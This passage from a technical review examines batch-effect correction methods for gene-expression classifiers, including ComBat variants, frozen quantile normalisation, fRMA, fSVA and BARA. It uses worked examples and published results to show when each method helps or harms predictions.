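Zhang and colleagues offer a mean-only version of ComBat, which sets δ to 1 and corrects only the offset. They tested it on 57 bladder cancer arrays in five batches of 4, 5, 11, 18 and 19. The batches differed significantly in mean (*P* < 0.0001) but not in variance (*P* > 0.33). Full ComBat still adjusted the variances. In the two smallest batches, where a single outlier can distort the variance estimate, it made gene expression less variable than it should have been, a problem that mean-only ComBat avoided.

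The mean-only version of ComBat is not always enough. In an experiment with 12 arrays in three batches, the variances differed between batches (*P* = 0.0005) and still differed after mean-only correction (*P* = 0.004). Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend testing for differences in mean and variance before choosing a version. In all four datasets they examined, the batches still differed in skewness or kurtosis, which describe the shape of a distribution, after full ComBat, because it adjusts only the mean and variance.

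### Keeping the training set fixed

Ordinary ComBat estimates α̂ and σ̂ from all the batches together. In the two-class example, the training scores average 1 and the new batch's scores average 2. If the two sets are the same size, the common average is 1.5, so ComBat raises the training scores by 0.5 and lowers the new scores by 0.5. The old threshold of 1 is then wrong for both sets, and accuracy is 81.2% on each until someone refits the model.

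Stein, Qu and colleagues (2015), in *Removing batch effects from purified plasma cell gene expression microarrays*, show what batch effects do to a test with a fixed cut-off. Their institute had developed GEP80, an 80-gene score that identifies high-risk patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The samples used to develop the score were prepared with one laboratory kit, and the institute changed kits in 2009. Stein and colleagues applied the score to 928 samples prepared with the old kit, 143 prepared with the new kit, and 288 and 273 from two outside trials.

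| Treatment of the data | High-risk share, old kit | High-risk share, other three batches |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 7.5% | More than 43% in each |
| Ordinary ComBat | At least 21% | At least 21% in each |
| M-ComBat | 7.3–7.7% | 7.3–7.7% in each |

Ordinary ComBat aligned the four batches with each other, but it roughly tripled the share classified as high-risk among the patients the institute had used to develop the score. M-ComBat, the group's modified version, adjusts the other batches to the mean and variance of the old-kit samples and leaves those samples unchanged.

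The close agreement after M-ComBat is not strong evidence that the new classifications are right. The method gives every gene the same mean and variance in each batch, which makes the score distributions more similar even if one trial enrolled sicker patients. Survival is a better check because a risk score should identify patients who do badly. When Stein and colleagues applied GEP80 to one of the outside trials, three-year survival in the high-risk group was 32.0% lower after M-ComBat than after ordinary ComBat. With GEP5, a five-gene score, it was 16.4% lower in the other trial. The smaller high-risk groups therefore contained a larger share of patients who died within three years.

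Zhang and colleagues' reference-batch ComBat follows the same principle. It measures each gene's offset and spread relative to the reference batch instead of the common average. It keeps the shrinkage step, which M-ComBat in effect drops. M-ComBat first standardises every batch by its own mean and standard deviation, so no batch differences remain to shrink. Hornung and colleagues therefore describe M-ComBat as a plain adjustment of location and scale.

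Hornung and colleagues use the name add-on ComBat for the procedure that Luo and colleagues had proposed for a single training batch. It leaves out *X*β, because nobody knows the new patients' outcomes, and takes the gene's level and standard deviation from the training set only:

*Z* = (*Y* − α̂_train) / σ̂_train

*Y*′ = (σ̂_train/δ′) × (*Z* − γ′) + α̂_train

Add-on ComBat takes only γ′ and δ′ from the new batch, so a hospital can use it with a model that someone else fitted years earlier. Hornung and colleagues say it requires access to the training data and new samples that arrive in large enough groups. With one training batch, the formulas use only two numbers per gene from the training set, so a developer could publish those and keep the patients' records private.

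If the training set contains several batches, the developer first adjusts them to each other, then fits the model and stores the estimates that are not specific to any one batch, to reuse them in later adjustments.

Zhang and colleagues compared the versions on a 50-gene signature for the activity of EGFR, a growth-signalling gene. They derived the signature from breast cells with artificially raised EGFR activity, then derived it again after combining these training data with a panel of breast cancer cell lines and, separately, with tumours from a large public collection. The table shows how many of the 50 genes the two signatures shared, and how well the predicted activity correlated with measured EGFR protein levels and with the response to erlotinib, a drug that blocks EGFR.

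| ComBat version | Genes shared | Correlation with protein, cell lines | Correlation with protein, tumours | Correlation with erlotinib response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20 of 50 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Mean-only | 44 of 50 | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.29 |
| Reference-batch | 50 of 50 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The number of shared genes reaches 50 by design, because reference-batch ComBat does not change the training data. The correlations are more informative, but the comparison had no uncorrected baseline and covered only one signature.

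A simulation in the same paper shows why ordinary ComBat does the most harm to a small, clean training set. The training batch had six samples with little noise, and the new batch had 600 much noisier patients. Ordinary ComBat inflated the variance of the training batch to match the patients. Before correction, a clustering algorithm perfectly separated the 100 signature genes from the 100 control genes in the training batch. Its accuracy fell to 54.5% after ordinary ComBat, where 50% is the worst possible score, but stayed at 100% after reference-batch ComBat. The researchers gave ComBat the patients' true levels of gene activity, which are unknown in practice, and the signal was less clear without them.

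### Set bias

Even when the training set is held fixed, a new patient's result depends on the other new patients in the same batch. Suppose a patient in the two-class example has a reading of 2.2 on the machine that adds 1, and the laboratory centres the reading together with those of four other patients. If the other four average 1.8, the batch mean is 1.88 and the adjusted score is 2.2 − 1.88 + 1 = 1.32, above the threshold. If they average 2.6, the batch mean is 2.52 and the adjusted score is 0.68, so the model classifies the same patient as healthy. With only four other patients, either average could easily occur by chance.

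This is test set bias, or set bias for short. In the example, about 19% of patients in batches of five would get a different result if the laboratory measured them with another random group of the same size, compared with 9% in batches of 20 and 5% in batches of 70. Zhang and colleagues instead use "set bias" for the changes that follow when a laboratory adds or removes whole batches. Reference-batch ComBat solves that problem, but it still estimates γ′ and δ′ from the patients in the new batch.

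In the PAM50 experiment on 198 breast tumours, patients changed subtype when Patil and colleagues rescaled them in smaller groups, which illustrates the random part of set bias. The journal version of that work, *Test set bias affects reproducibility of gene signatures* (2015), is a chapter of *Assessing reproducibility and value in genomic signatures* (Patil, 2016), which gives the rescaling formula. For each gene, the software maps the group's 2.5th percentile to 0 and its 97.5th percentile to 1. With only two patients, every gene becomes roughly 0 in one and roughly 1 in the other, however small the difference between them, so most of the information about the individual tumour is lost.

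Patil and colleagues also varied the mix of tumours in the group while keeping its size at 40. They changed the share of ER-negative tumours from 0% to 100%, drew 100 random groups at each setting, and compared each tumour's subtype with the one it received when they rescaled all 198 together. Agreement was close to its highest when about 32% of the group was ER-negative, as in the full set, and it fell as the share moved away from that. A larger group reduces the random part of set bias, but it does not remove the part caused by a hospital's unusual mix of patients, which shifts the average however many patients are measured.

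The rescaling may not be necessary for PAM50, which compares rankings of genes within one tumour. When Patil and colleagues skipped it, no tumour's subtype changed when the size or make-up of the group changed. To see whether skipping it reduced accuracy, they built models that predict tumour grade on each of three makes of microarray, with 198, 337 and 1,992 patients, and tested each model on the other two makes. Averaged over the two grades, accuracy with and without rescaling differed by at most 3 percentage points in all six pairings of training and test microarrays, and each approach was more accurate in three.

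A laboratory that needs an offset can estimate it once from a large group of samples and apply it to every later sample from the same machine. Each result then depends only on the patient's own reading and on fixed numbers. The same approach works for a scanner in the training set, because its offset is known from training. It fails when the laboratory changes its machine or reagents, and it does not work for a scanner that was not in the training set.

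## Correcting new samples one at a time

A batch average cannot be computed from a single new patient. But one microarray contains tens of thousands of readings, and a change of machine or reagent usually affects many of them together. A laboratory can compare these readings with values stored from the training set, or from an archive of older samples, and correct the patient's array without waiting for others. The stored values are fixed, or "frozen", so the result does not depend on which other samples are in the batch.

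### Frozen quantiles

Quantile normalisation gives every array the same set of values. The software sorts each array's readings, averages the smallest readings across all the arrays, then the second smallest, and so on. It then replaces each reading with the average for its rank. In *Microarray Based Diagnosis Profits from Better Documentation of Gene Expression Signatures*, Kostka and Spang (2008) introduced the add-on version, which takes the averages from the training arrays only.

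Here is an example with four genes and three training arrays:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Gene D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training array 1 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 3 |
| Training array 2 | 6 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| Training array 3 | 4 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| New array | 8 | 5 | 15 | 7 |
| New array after normalisation | 6 | 2 | 10 | 4 |

The smallest readings on the three training arrays are 2, 3 and 1, which average 2. The averages for the other ranks are 4, 6 and 10. The laboratory stores these four averages. On the new array, gene B has the lowest reading, so the laboratory replaces it with 2. It replaces the readings for genes D, A and C with 4, 6 and 10. The new array's readings were higher overall than the training arrays' readings, and the replacement removes this difference.

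Without the stored numbers, quantile normalisation leaves a single array unchanged, because the average over one array is the array itself.

The method removes any distortion that keeps the genes in the same order, such as a machine that reads everything too high or stretches the scale. It does not remove an offset that affects one gene. If the new chip read gene D as 9 instead of 7, gene D would overtake gene A. Gene D would then become 6 and gene A 4, so both would be wrong by 2 although the chip misread only one of them. On a real array, thousands of genes have similar values, so a misread gene keeps nearly all of its offset, while the genes it overtakes move by only one rank each.

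Kostka and Spang began with a case from a breast cancer study of 89 patients. They trained a classifier on some of the patients and applied it to one outside the training set. The classifier predicted no relapse when they normalised her array together with the rest of the study, but a relapse when they normalised it separately with the same procedure.

They then measured how often this happens in eight cancer studies. From each study they repeatedly drew 20, 30 or 40 arrays, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to other patients from the same study. They compared each patient's diagnosis with the one the patient would have received if their array had been normalised together with the training arrays. When they normalised new arrays separately, the median agreement was 82%, and in the worst study it was 70%. When they used the training set's stored values, both figures rose to 99%.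 The number of training arrays made little difference.

These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, so a classifier that was wrong about every patient could still score 100%. The new arrays also came from the same study as the training arrays, and Kostka and Spang point out that data from another centre would bring further problems.

In the earlier experiment by Wu, Huang and Qin, frozen quantile normalisation clearly reduced prediction error. Across 34 datasets, Hornung and colleagues found that add-on quantile normalisation often gave better predictions than normalising each test set separately, and never worse ones. They recommend it when new samples do not arrive in groups. When a group was large enough to adjust each gene's average, also normalising the samples did not improve predictions further and often made them slightly worse. There was probably no further gain because adjusting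 every gene also aligns the overall distribution of each array.

### Frozen probe parameters

A microarray measures each gene with a set of probes, and some probes consistently read higher than others. RMA, the preprocessing method in most of these experiments, estimates each probe's effect by comparing arrays, which again requires a group of arrays. Kostka and Spang store these effects too. Suppose a gene has three probes with stored effects of −1, 0 and 2, and on a new array they read 6, 7.5 and 9. Subtracting the effects gives 7, 7.5 and 7, and the median, 7, is the gene's expression.

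fRMA (frozen RMA) applies this idea to a large public archive instead of one training set. McCall and Irizarry (2011), in *Thawing Frozen Robust Multi-array Analysis (fRMA)*, list five sets of stored values:

- the reference distribution for quantile normalisation
- the effect of each probe
- the variance of each probe within batches
- the variance of each probe between batches
- the average standard deviation within each gene's set of probes

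fRMA uses the two variances to give less weight to unreliable probes. A probe whose measurements vary between laboratories gets little weight, even if it is consistent within each one.

The archive must therefore include many batches. The standard versions use 5 arrays from each of 200 batches, where a batch is one tissue type in one study. McCall and Irizarry preprocessed the same array 100 times, each time with stored values from a different random selection of archive arrays, and measured how much the expression values varied. The typical deviation was 0.19 with 300 archive arrays from 100 batches and 0.46 with 300 arrays from only 20 batches.

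*Frozen robust multiarray analysis (fRMA)* (2010) reports that fRMA does about as well as RMA on a single batch and better on several. McCall and Irizarry later tested fRMA on data with known gene concentrations and added batch effects, training it on the test data alone. A gene with medium expression and a true fourfold change had a 23% chance of being among the 100 largest measured changes with fRMA, compared with 15% with RMA. This test measured the quality of the expression values, and a classifier would not necessarily improve as much.

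For a growing study, the main advantage of fRMA is that a patient's values never change after preprocessing, whereas with RMA each new array alters all the earlier values. McCall and Irizarry also tried fRMA on 200 breast tumours that a study had collected over 477 days. Stored values from the first three batches gave nearly the same expression values as those from all 13.

fRMA works only within one type of chip, because another type has different probes. To combine two types, McCall and Irizarry suggest preprocessing each one separately and then applying a batch correction method such as ComBat. fRMA also does not know how a particular laboratory's reagents shift a particular gene.

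### How frozen surrogate variable analysis cleans the training set

Frozen surrogate variable analysis (fSVA) can correct offsets that differ from gene to gene. It learns from the training set which genes tend to shift together for technical reasons, then checks for the same pattern in the new sample. It doesn't require batch labels.

Parker and colleagues start from the model

*X* = *BS* + Γ*G* + *U*

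Here *X* is the whole table of training data, with one row per gene and one column per sample, whereas in the ComBat formula it stood for the sample's condition. *S* contains the known outcomes, for example 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one, and *B* contains the effect of the outcome on each gene. Each row of *G* is a surrogate variable, which represents one hidden influence and has one value per sample. Γ contains the strength of each influence on each gene, and *U* is random noise.

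Ordinary surrogate variable analysis (SVA) estimates these quantities in the training set, where the outcomes are known:

1. For each gene, estimate the probability π_γ that the hidden influences affect it. Then estimate the probability π_b that the outcome affects it too.
2. Give the gene the weight *w* = π_γ(1 − π_b). The weight is close to 1 if the gene responds to the hidden influences but not to the outcome.
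3. Multiply each row of *X* by its gene's weight and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits a table into patterns ordered by how much of the variation they explain. In symbols, *WX* = *LDV*ᵀ, where *W* contains the weights. *L* has one value per gene for each pattern, *V* has one value per sample, and *D* gives the size of each pattern.
4. Take the first few columns of *V* as the estimate of *G*, and return to step 1 with this estimate. A statistical test determines how many columns to use.
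5. After the last round, fit a regression of each gene on *S* and the estimated *G*. This gives estimates of *B* and Γ.
6. Subtract the estimated Γ*G* from *X*, and train a classifier on the cleaned data.

The surrogate variables must be columns of *V*, because a surrogate variable needs one value per sample and the columns of *L* have one value per gene. The paper describes them as left singular vectors, which would be the columns of *L*, but its account of the fast version uses the columns of *V*, as does the software.

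Step 6 changes the training data, so a developer has to apply fSVA before fitting the model. Unlike add-on ComBat with a single training batch, fSVA cannot correct new samples for a finished test without retraining the model.

### Correcting the new sample

For a new sample, fSVA keeps the weights *W* and the coefficients Γ from the training set and estimates only the new sample's own values of the surrogate variables, *g*. The corrected sample is

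*x*′ = *x* − Γ*g*

The exact version adds the new sample to the training data as one extra column, applies the stored weights and repeats the decomposition. The last row of *V* then gives *g* for the new sample. Parker and colleagues add only one new sample at a time, because with many at once the decomposition would mostly pick up what the new samples share with each other rather than with the training set.

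The fast version avoids repeating the decomposition. Rearranging *WX* = *LDV*ᵀ gives *V*ᵀ = *D*⁻¹*L*ᵀ*WX*, so the fixed matrix *P* = *D*⁻¹*L*ᵀ*W* turns gene readings into surrogate variables. For a new sample *x*, these are *g* = *Px*. (The paper has *P*ᵀ here, but the dimensions only match with *P*.) This is an approximation because the new sample no longer influences the patterns. With 100 training and 100 new samples, the exact version took 133.9 seconds on a desktop computer and the fast version took 1.3 seconds.

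Suppose the training set comes from two machines, and one surrogate variable is −1 for samples from the first machine and +1 for samples from the second. Genes A, B and C are unrelated to the disease and have a weight of 1. Gene D responds to the disease and has a weight of 0. The coefficients in Γ are 1, 1, −1 and 0.5. A new patient's readings, relative to the training average, are 1.2, 0.8, −1.0 and 1.5. The value of *g* that best fits the three weighted genes is

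*g* = (1 × 1.2 + 1 × 0.8 + 1 × 1.0) / (1² + 1² + 1²) = 1

The sample resembles those from the second machine on the three genes, so fSVA subtracts 0.5 × 1 from gene D's reading, which leaves 1.0 as the part due to the patient. It estimates *g* without using gene D's reading, so a patient with a very active gene D would get the same correction.

The published software does not quite follow the paper. In the 2020 version of the code, *R/fsva.R*, the fast version is the default, and it centres and rescales *g* across the group of new samples. For a single sample, this step divides zero by zero. For a group, it makes each patient's correction depend on the other patients, which brings back test set bias. The corrections also average to zero over the group, so every gene's average stays the same. If all the new samples come from one new machine, the machine's average offset therefore remains.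 Subtracting the training averages from each new sample before applying *P* would make the group unnecessary. The exact version in the same code handles samples one at a time. The *sva* package, which contains fSVA, is still in the current release of Bioconductor, a collection of genomics software.

### What fSVA assumes about the new batch

fSVA can only recognise patterns that were present in the training set. If a third machine misreads gene D alone, genes A, B and C look normal, *g* is 0 and fSVA corrects nothing. A worse case is a machine that shifts A, B and C exactly as the second machine did but lowers gene D by 0.5 instead of raising it. A patient with a true value of 1.0 then has a reading of 0.5. fSVA subtracts another 0.5, which doubles the error.

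Parker and colleagues themselves state that the hidden influences must affect much the same genes, with similar strength, in the training set and the new samples. They add that small training sets may not meet this condition.

The condition probably failed in an example from Hornung and colleagues, who used gene-expression data from 67 placentas, 27 of them from pregnancies in which the fetus had grown too little. The samples came in batches of 20 and 47, and they trained on one batch to predict the other. With the smaller batch as the training set, both versions of fSVA made predictions much worse than no correction. With the larger batch, uncorrected predictions were no better than guessing, and only the fast version of fSVA improved on them. On a plot of the two main directions of variation, the batches were further apart after fSVA than before it. This was a single dataset, but their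 comparison of 34 studies also found that fSVA never improved predictions across studies and often harmed them.

SVA also causes a problem in the training set because it uses the known outcomes. If a gene unrelated to the disease happens to average 0.2 higher in the sick training patients, SVA treats the gap as an effect of the disease and preserves it while removing some of the variation around the two averages. This makes the gap stand out more than it should. New samples cannot be corrected this way because their outcomes are unknown, so a classifier can perform better on the corrected training data than it will in use. Hornung and colleagues compare this to overfitting.

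### The original evidence for fSVA

Parker and colleagues first tested fSVA on simulated data with 100 training samples, 100 new samples and 10,000 features. Both sets contained two batches and two outcomes in equal numbers. Batch and outcome were uncorrelated in the new samples, but their correlation in the training set ranged from 0 to above 0.9. The batch coefficients varied three or four times as widely as the outcome coefficients, to imitate a subtle disease signal under a strong batch effect. In two of the three scenarios, batch affected 50% of the features, outcome affected 50%, and both affected 40%. The percentages published for the third scenario (80% for batch, 80% for outcome and 50% for both) cannot all be right, since two groups that each contain 80% of the features must share at least 60%.

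They trained PAM and repeated each simulation 100 times. Accuracy varied a lot between repetitions, but the order of the methods was fairly stable:

- With no correlation between batch and outcome, it was unclear whether fSVA helped.
- With a correlation, both versions of fSVA generally did better than no correction. They also did better than cleaning the training set and leaving the new samples alone.
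- The exact version was usually more accurate than the fast one, except at the highest correlations.
- Above a correlation of about 0.85, the benefit of every method shrank, because SVA could no longer tell batch from outcome.

Correcting only the training set also generally worked better than no correction, so part of the benefit came from a better model, which add-on correction cannot produce.

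The simulation was favourable to fSVA because the data came from the equation that fSVA fits, and the new samples came from the same two batches as the training set, with the same coefficients Γ.

Parker and colleagues also used nine public microarray studies. They randomly split each study in half, trained PAM on one half after SVA, and predicted the other half after exact fSVA. They repeated this 100 times per study.

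| Study | Accuracy without correction | Change with fSVA, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GSE13041 | 61% | +7 (5 to 10) |
| GSE2034 | 51% | +3 (1 to 5) |
| GSE7696 | 78% | +2 (1 to 4) |
| GSE10927 | 97% | +2 (1 to 2) |
| GSE13911 | 93% | +1 (0 to 1) |
| GSE6764 | 74% | +1 (−1 to 3) |
| GSE2603 | 68% | −2 (−4 to 0) |
| GSE2990 | 59% | −2 (−4 to 0) |
| GSE4183 | 89% | −2 (−3 to 0) |

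Five studies improved significantly, by 1 to 7 points. Parker and colleagues count the other four as undecided, but three of those were losses close to significant, with intervals that end at zero after rounding. The average change over the nine studies is about 1 point, and most of it comes from one study. The intervals also understate the uncertainty, because the 100 splits reuse the same patients.

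The most important limitation is that the "new" samples were random halves of the same study. Any batch large enough to matter was almost certainly in both halves, so the classifier and fSVA were trained on data that included its effects. The experiment tested whether fSVA can remove known batch effects from individual samples, but not whether it can remove the effects of an unseen batch, which is the problem a hospital faces when it adopts a test from elsewhere.

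### Reference samples in both batches

A laboratory that runs the same reference material in every batch can also use it to measure the offset of an unseen batch. The laboratory can then correct a new sample even if it comes from the only patient in that batch.

How well this works depends on the reference. In the two-class example, scores vary between healthy people with a standard deviation of 1, and accuracy is 84.1% without an offset. Suppose the laboratory measures three healthy people on the old machine and three others on the new one. The difference between their averages has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3) = 0.82, and accuracy after correction averages 78.1%. If the laboratory instead measures the same material three times on each machine, and repeat measurements vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error falls to 0.16 and accuracy averages 83.8%, the same as after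 centring on 70 new patients.

Gradin, Lindstedt and Johansson (2019), in *Batch adjustment by reference alignment (BARA)*, combine reference samples with a compression of the data. Their method has five steps:

1. Subtract each gene's training average from the training data, and use a singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the training samples vary most. Keep enough directions to retain at least 90% of the variance.
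2. Subtract the same training averages from the new samples, and express both sets of data as positions along these directions.
3. For each direction, subtract the average position of the training set's reference samples from that of the new batch's reference samples.
4. Subtract this difference from every new sample.
5. Convert both sets back into gene readings and add the training averages again.

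The classifier trains on the compressed training data, which stay the same whatever arrives later. If *m* is the list of training averages, *d* the difference between the two groups of reference samples for each gene, and *Q* the matrix of retained directions, the five steps reduce to

*x*′ = *m* + *QQ*ᵀ(*x* − *d* − *m*)

BARA is therefore simple reference centring (subtracting *d*) followed by a filter that discards everything outside the retained directions. The filter also removes any error in *d* outside those directions, which helps when *d* comes from only a few samples. But it could remove a disease signal that accounts for little of the variance.

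To test the method, Gradin and colleagues used 25 of the datasets that Hornung and colleagues had collected for predicting sex. They used each dataset in turn for training and the other 24 for testing. They trained three kinds of classifier on the 500 genes that differed most between men and women in the training set. The table gives the average Matthews correlation.

| Correction | Nearest neighbours | Random forest | Support vector machine |
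|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| BARA | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Reference centring | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Mean-centring | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| ComBat | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Exact fSVA | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.39 |

BARA was the only method that gave better results than no correction with all three classifiers. Its advantage was modest with nearest neighbours and random forests and large with the support vector machine. The results varied widely between training sets, with standard deviations of 0.20 to 0.31 for BARA.

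Much of the gain seems to come from the filter. With random forests, reference centring alone did worse than no correction, and with the support vector machine it scored 0.51, compared with 0.78 for BARA. Gradin and colleagues did not test the filter without reference samples, so how much the references contributed is unknown.

The reference samples also came from different people in each dataset. For each pair of datasets, the researchers picked three people of the same sex from the training set and three others of that sex from the test set, so the difference between the groups included differences between people and between the tissues the studies had sampled. A stable reference material measured in both datasets might do better. On the other hand, choosing people of the same sex required knowing the outcome for three of the new samples, which the methods without references did not use.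 The researchers removed these three from the test set before scoring the predictions, and repeated the selection ten times for each test set.

They also varied the number of reference samples from one to six. Performance changed little but was lowest with one. BARA corrects only the average position along each direction, so a new machine that adds noise or stretches the scale would still cause errors, no matter how many reference samples the laboratory ran.

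Laboratory experiments often already include suitable references. *Classification of Developmental Toxicants in a Human iPSC Transcriptomics-Based Test* describes a test that classifies chemicals by their effect on gene expression in human stem cells. The researchers preprocessed each array with fRMA, then subtracted each gene's average in the control samples of the same batch. fRMA's frozen values put all arrays on a common scale, and subtracting the control averages removed the offsets that remained for individual genes.

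## Why alignment can fail when the mix of outcomes changes

Alignment methods such as mean-centring are meant to remove batch effects, but they also remove real differences between groups of patients, such as a lower share of sick people. The resulting loss of accuracy depends on how far the mix of outcomes differs from that in the training set and on how strongly the disease affects each feature.

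### What centring leaves behind

Suppose a feature averages 0 in healthy people and Δ in sick people. A share π of the training set is sick, so the training mean is πΔ. In the new batch, a share π′ is sick and the machine adds γ to every reading, so the batch mean is π′Δ + γ. Centring subtracts the batch mean and adds the training mean. For a person whose true value is *x*, the result is

*x* + γ − (π′Δ + γ) + πΔ = *x* + (π − π′)Δ

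Centring a new batch on the training mean removes the machine's offset, γ, but adds an offset of (π − π′)Δ, where π and π′ are the proportions of cases in the training data and the new batch, and Δ is how much higher the mean is in cases than in non-cases. Centring therefore shrinks the offset only if |γ| is greater than |π − π′|Δ.

In the two-class example, Δ is 2, half the training set is sick and the threshold is 1. If only 10% of the new patients are sick, centring leaves an offset of 0.8. Specificity falls from 84.1% to 57.9%, and accuracy is 61.8%. Without correction, accuracy would be 54.8% if the machine added 1 and 84.1% if it added nothing.

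| Share of new patients who are sick | Offset left by centring | Accuracy after centring | Accuracy without correction, machine adds 1 | Accuracy without correction, no machine offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 84.1% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 82.7% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| 30% | 0.4 | 78.4% | 64.3% | 84.1% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 71.3% | 59.5% | 84.1% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 61.8% | 54.8% | 84.1% |

Centring makes the new batch's average equal the training average, so the model labels roughly the same proportion of people sick as it did in training. In the clinic where 10% are sick, it labels 47.5% sick after centring, compared with 22.7% with accurate, uncorrected readings.

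Accuracy also depends on the direction of the offset. If the machine reads 1 too low, accuracy in this clinic is 92.9% without correction. When few people are sick, the best threshold is higher (about 2.1 instead of 1), and low readings have the same effect as raising the threshold. However, the model would still miss half of the sick patients.

For a linear score, the leftover offset is the same for everyone in the batch, so the AUC stays at 0.92. But the offsets add up across genes. In the earlier score, which sums 100 genes that each average 0.2 higher in sick patients, centring leaves an offset of 0.08 per gene when the share of sick patients falls from 50% to 10%. These offsets all raise the score, by 8 points in total, whereas the machine offsets of 0.5 with random signs shift it by about 5. Centring correctly removes the machine's offset from genes unrelated to the disease, so the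 batches can look better aligned on a plot of all genes while the predictions get worse.

### PAM50 on tumours of one kind

*Molecular subtyping for clinically defined breast cancer subgroups* (Zhao, Rødland and colleagues, 2015) measured this effect with the PAM50 breast cancer test, using 139 tumours of known subtype from the test's training set. When the 57 Basal tumours were centred on their own medians, the test classified only 12 of them correctly. Accuracy for groups of a single subtype was between 17% and 33%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five subtypes. Centring such a group removes the shared expression pattern that identifies its subtype.

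They then varied the share of ER-positive tumours from 0% to 100%. Standard centring was about as good as their own method only when 50% to 80% of the tumours were ER-positive. Applying PAM50 without centring was worst. Patil and colleagues had found that skipping the rescaling did little harm, but they had trained their models on data in the same form as the test data. The difference is probably because PAM50's stored profiles come from centred data. Leek reports that varying only the mix of ER status in the group changed up to 30% of the predictions for the same patients.

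Zhao, Rødland and colleagues instead propose centring each gene on a percentile chosen to suit the group. The gene *ESR1*, which encodes the oestrogen receptor, had a median of 1.68 in the training set, which was the 20th percentile among the ER-positive training tumours. For a Norwegian set of 48 ER-positive tumours, the method therefore subtracts its 20th percentile, 1.3. Standard centring would subtract its median, 3.34, and make high *ESR1* activity look average.

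This lowered the error rate from 28% to 11% on the ER-positive training tumours and from 41% to 5% on the ER-negative ones. The percentiles came from these same tumours, which favours the method. On 77 triple-negative tumours (those without oestrogen, progesterone or HER2 receptors) from another source, disagreement with the published subtypes fell from 53% to 6.5%. The published subtypes were also PAM50 results, from an analysis of the tumours within a large mixed cohort.

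The method can be used without knowing patients' outcomes, as long as doctors can separately measure a related characteristic, such as ER status, and there are enough new patients to estimate a percentile.

### Why random forests suffer most

Hornung and colleagues found that no correction method improved random forests' predictions of sex overall. The methods that align averages did substantial harm with five of the 34 training datasets, in which the numbers of men and women were significantly more unequal than in the others (*P* = 0.0055). When the researchers left out the training sets with unequal numbers, the same methods improved the forests' predictions quite strongly. They noticed the pattern only after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test would give.

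The problem was the difference between π and π′, not the imbalance itself. When a training set is 90% women, the test sets will usually have a more even mix. A decision tree also splits on the genes that best separate the sexes, which have the largest Δ and therefore the largest leftover offset.

Suppose 90% of the training set and half of the new batch are women, and women read 2 units higher on three independent genes. Centring adds 0.8 units to every reading in the new batch. With a split halfway between the averages for men and women, the share of men on the correct side falls from 84.1% to 57.9%. If a tree classifies someone as a man only when all three genes fall below such splits, it recognises 60% of men without correction and 19% after centring. A forest takes the majority vote of its trees, so it classifies a typical man correctly without correction but misclassifies him by a clear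 margin after centring.

Hornung and colleagues observed this in the five problem datasets. After ComBat, the forests assigned almost all new samples to the sex over-represented in training, which did not happen without correction. They expect the problem to affect all classifiers to some extent, but random forests most, because errors accumulate from split to split. They measured only the Matthews correlation, so it is unclear whether a different voting threshold would have recovered some of the lost performance.

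### Supplying the outcome to the correction

Researchers who compare known groups usually avoid this problem by giving the correction method the group labels, which new samples do not have.

Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) showed in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that batch correction can mislead even when the labels are known. Any error in the estimated batch effect shifts all samples in that batch together. If the groups are unevenly spread over the batches, this error looks like a difference between groups, and a later test that assumes the corrected data are free of batch effects does not account for it.

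For example, suppose one batch holds 10 patients and 50 controls and another holds 50 patients and 10 controls. Comparisons within batches contain as much information as a balanced study of 67 people, but the later test is calculated as if the study were balanced and had 120. This underestimates the variance of the group difference by a factor of 1.8 and raises the false positive rate from the intended 5% to about 14%. A larger study with the same proportions has the same problem.

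Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed an experiment that compared a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version. When they corrected the data using ComBat with the treatment labels, 2,011 genes appeared to differ between the drugs. When they instead included the batch in the statistical test, 11 genes appeared to differ. ComBat with group labels also produced too many small *P* values when they replaced a dataset with random numbers.

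*Overcoming the impacts of two-step batch effect correction on gene expression estimation* calls such corrections two-step methods, as opposed to one-step methods, which handle batch and group in a single model.

Training a predictor on data corrected with the outcome labels is also a two-step procedure, and it carries the same risk of overfitting as SVA.

*A new blood based epigenetic age predictor for adolescents and young adults* (Aanes, Bleka and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates a person's age from chemical marks on DNA, called methylation, at 267 sites. It is meant for people without a birth certificate, so the label, their age, is missing. The law may treat an 18-year-old differently from a child. The training data came from several studies and clustered by study, a sign of batch effects. The test set was 920 people from a British twin study, all aged 18.

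The researchers used ComBat with a Finnish study as the reference batch. When they supplied everyone's true age, the clustering by study disappeared and predictions on the test set improved. Without the ages, predictions became considerably worse than with no batch correction. This follows from the derivation. If the reference participants average 25 years, for example, aligning a group of 18-year-olds with them makes the whole group look about seven years too old. The improvement with true ages doesn't show that the method would work in practice, because the correction used the same ages the model was supposed to predict.

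Aanes and colleagues also tried giving ComBat the model's predicted ages, but this did no better than leaving out batch correction. This is expected if the predictions already contain the batch effect. If a batch effect makes everyone look two years too old, ComBat will treat those two years as real and preserve them. The final model uses no batch correction, and its median error on the test set was just under 0.7 years.

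### A limit on every alignment method

More sophisticated alignment doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a correction gives the new samples' features exactly the same distribution as the training features. The model then calls the same share *q* of people sick in both sets. If the shares who are actually sick are π in the training set and π′ in the new samples, the model's error rates are at least |*q* − π| and |*q* − π′| respectively, so they add up to at least |π − π′|. With 50% sick in training and 10% in the new clinic, a model that makes no errors on the training set must be wrong about at least 40% of the new patients.

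Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a related bound that also covers partial alignment:

ε_train + ε_new ≥ ½ (*d*_outcomes − *d*_features)²

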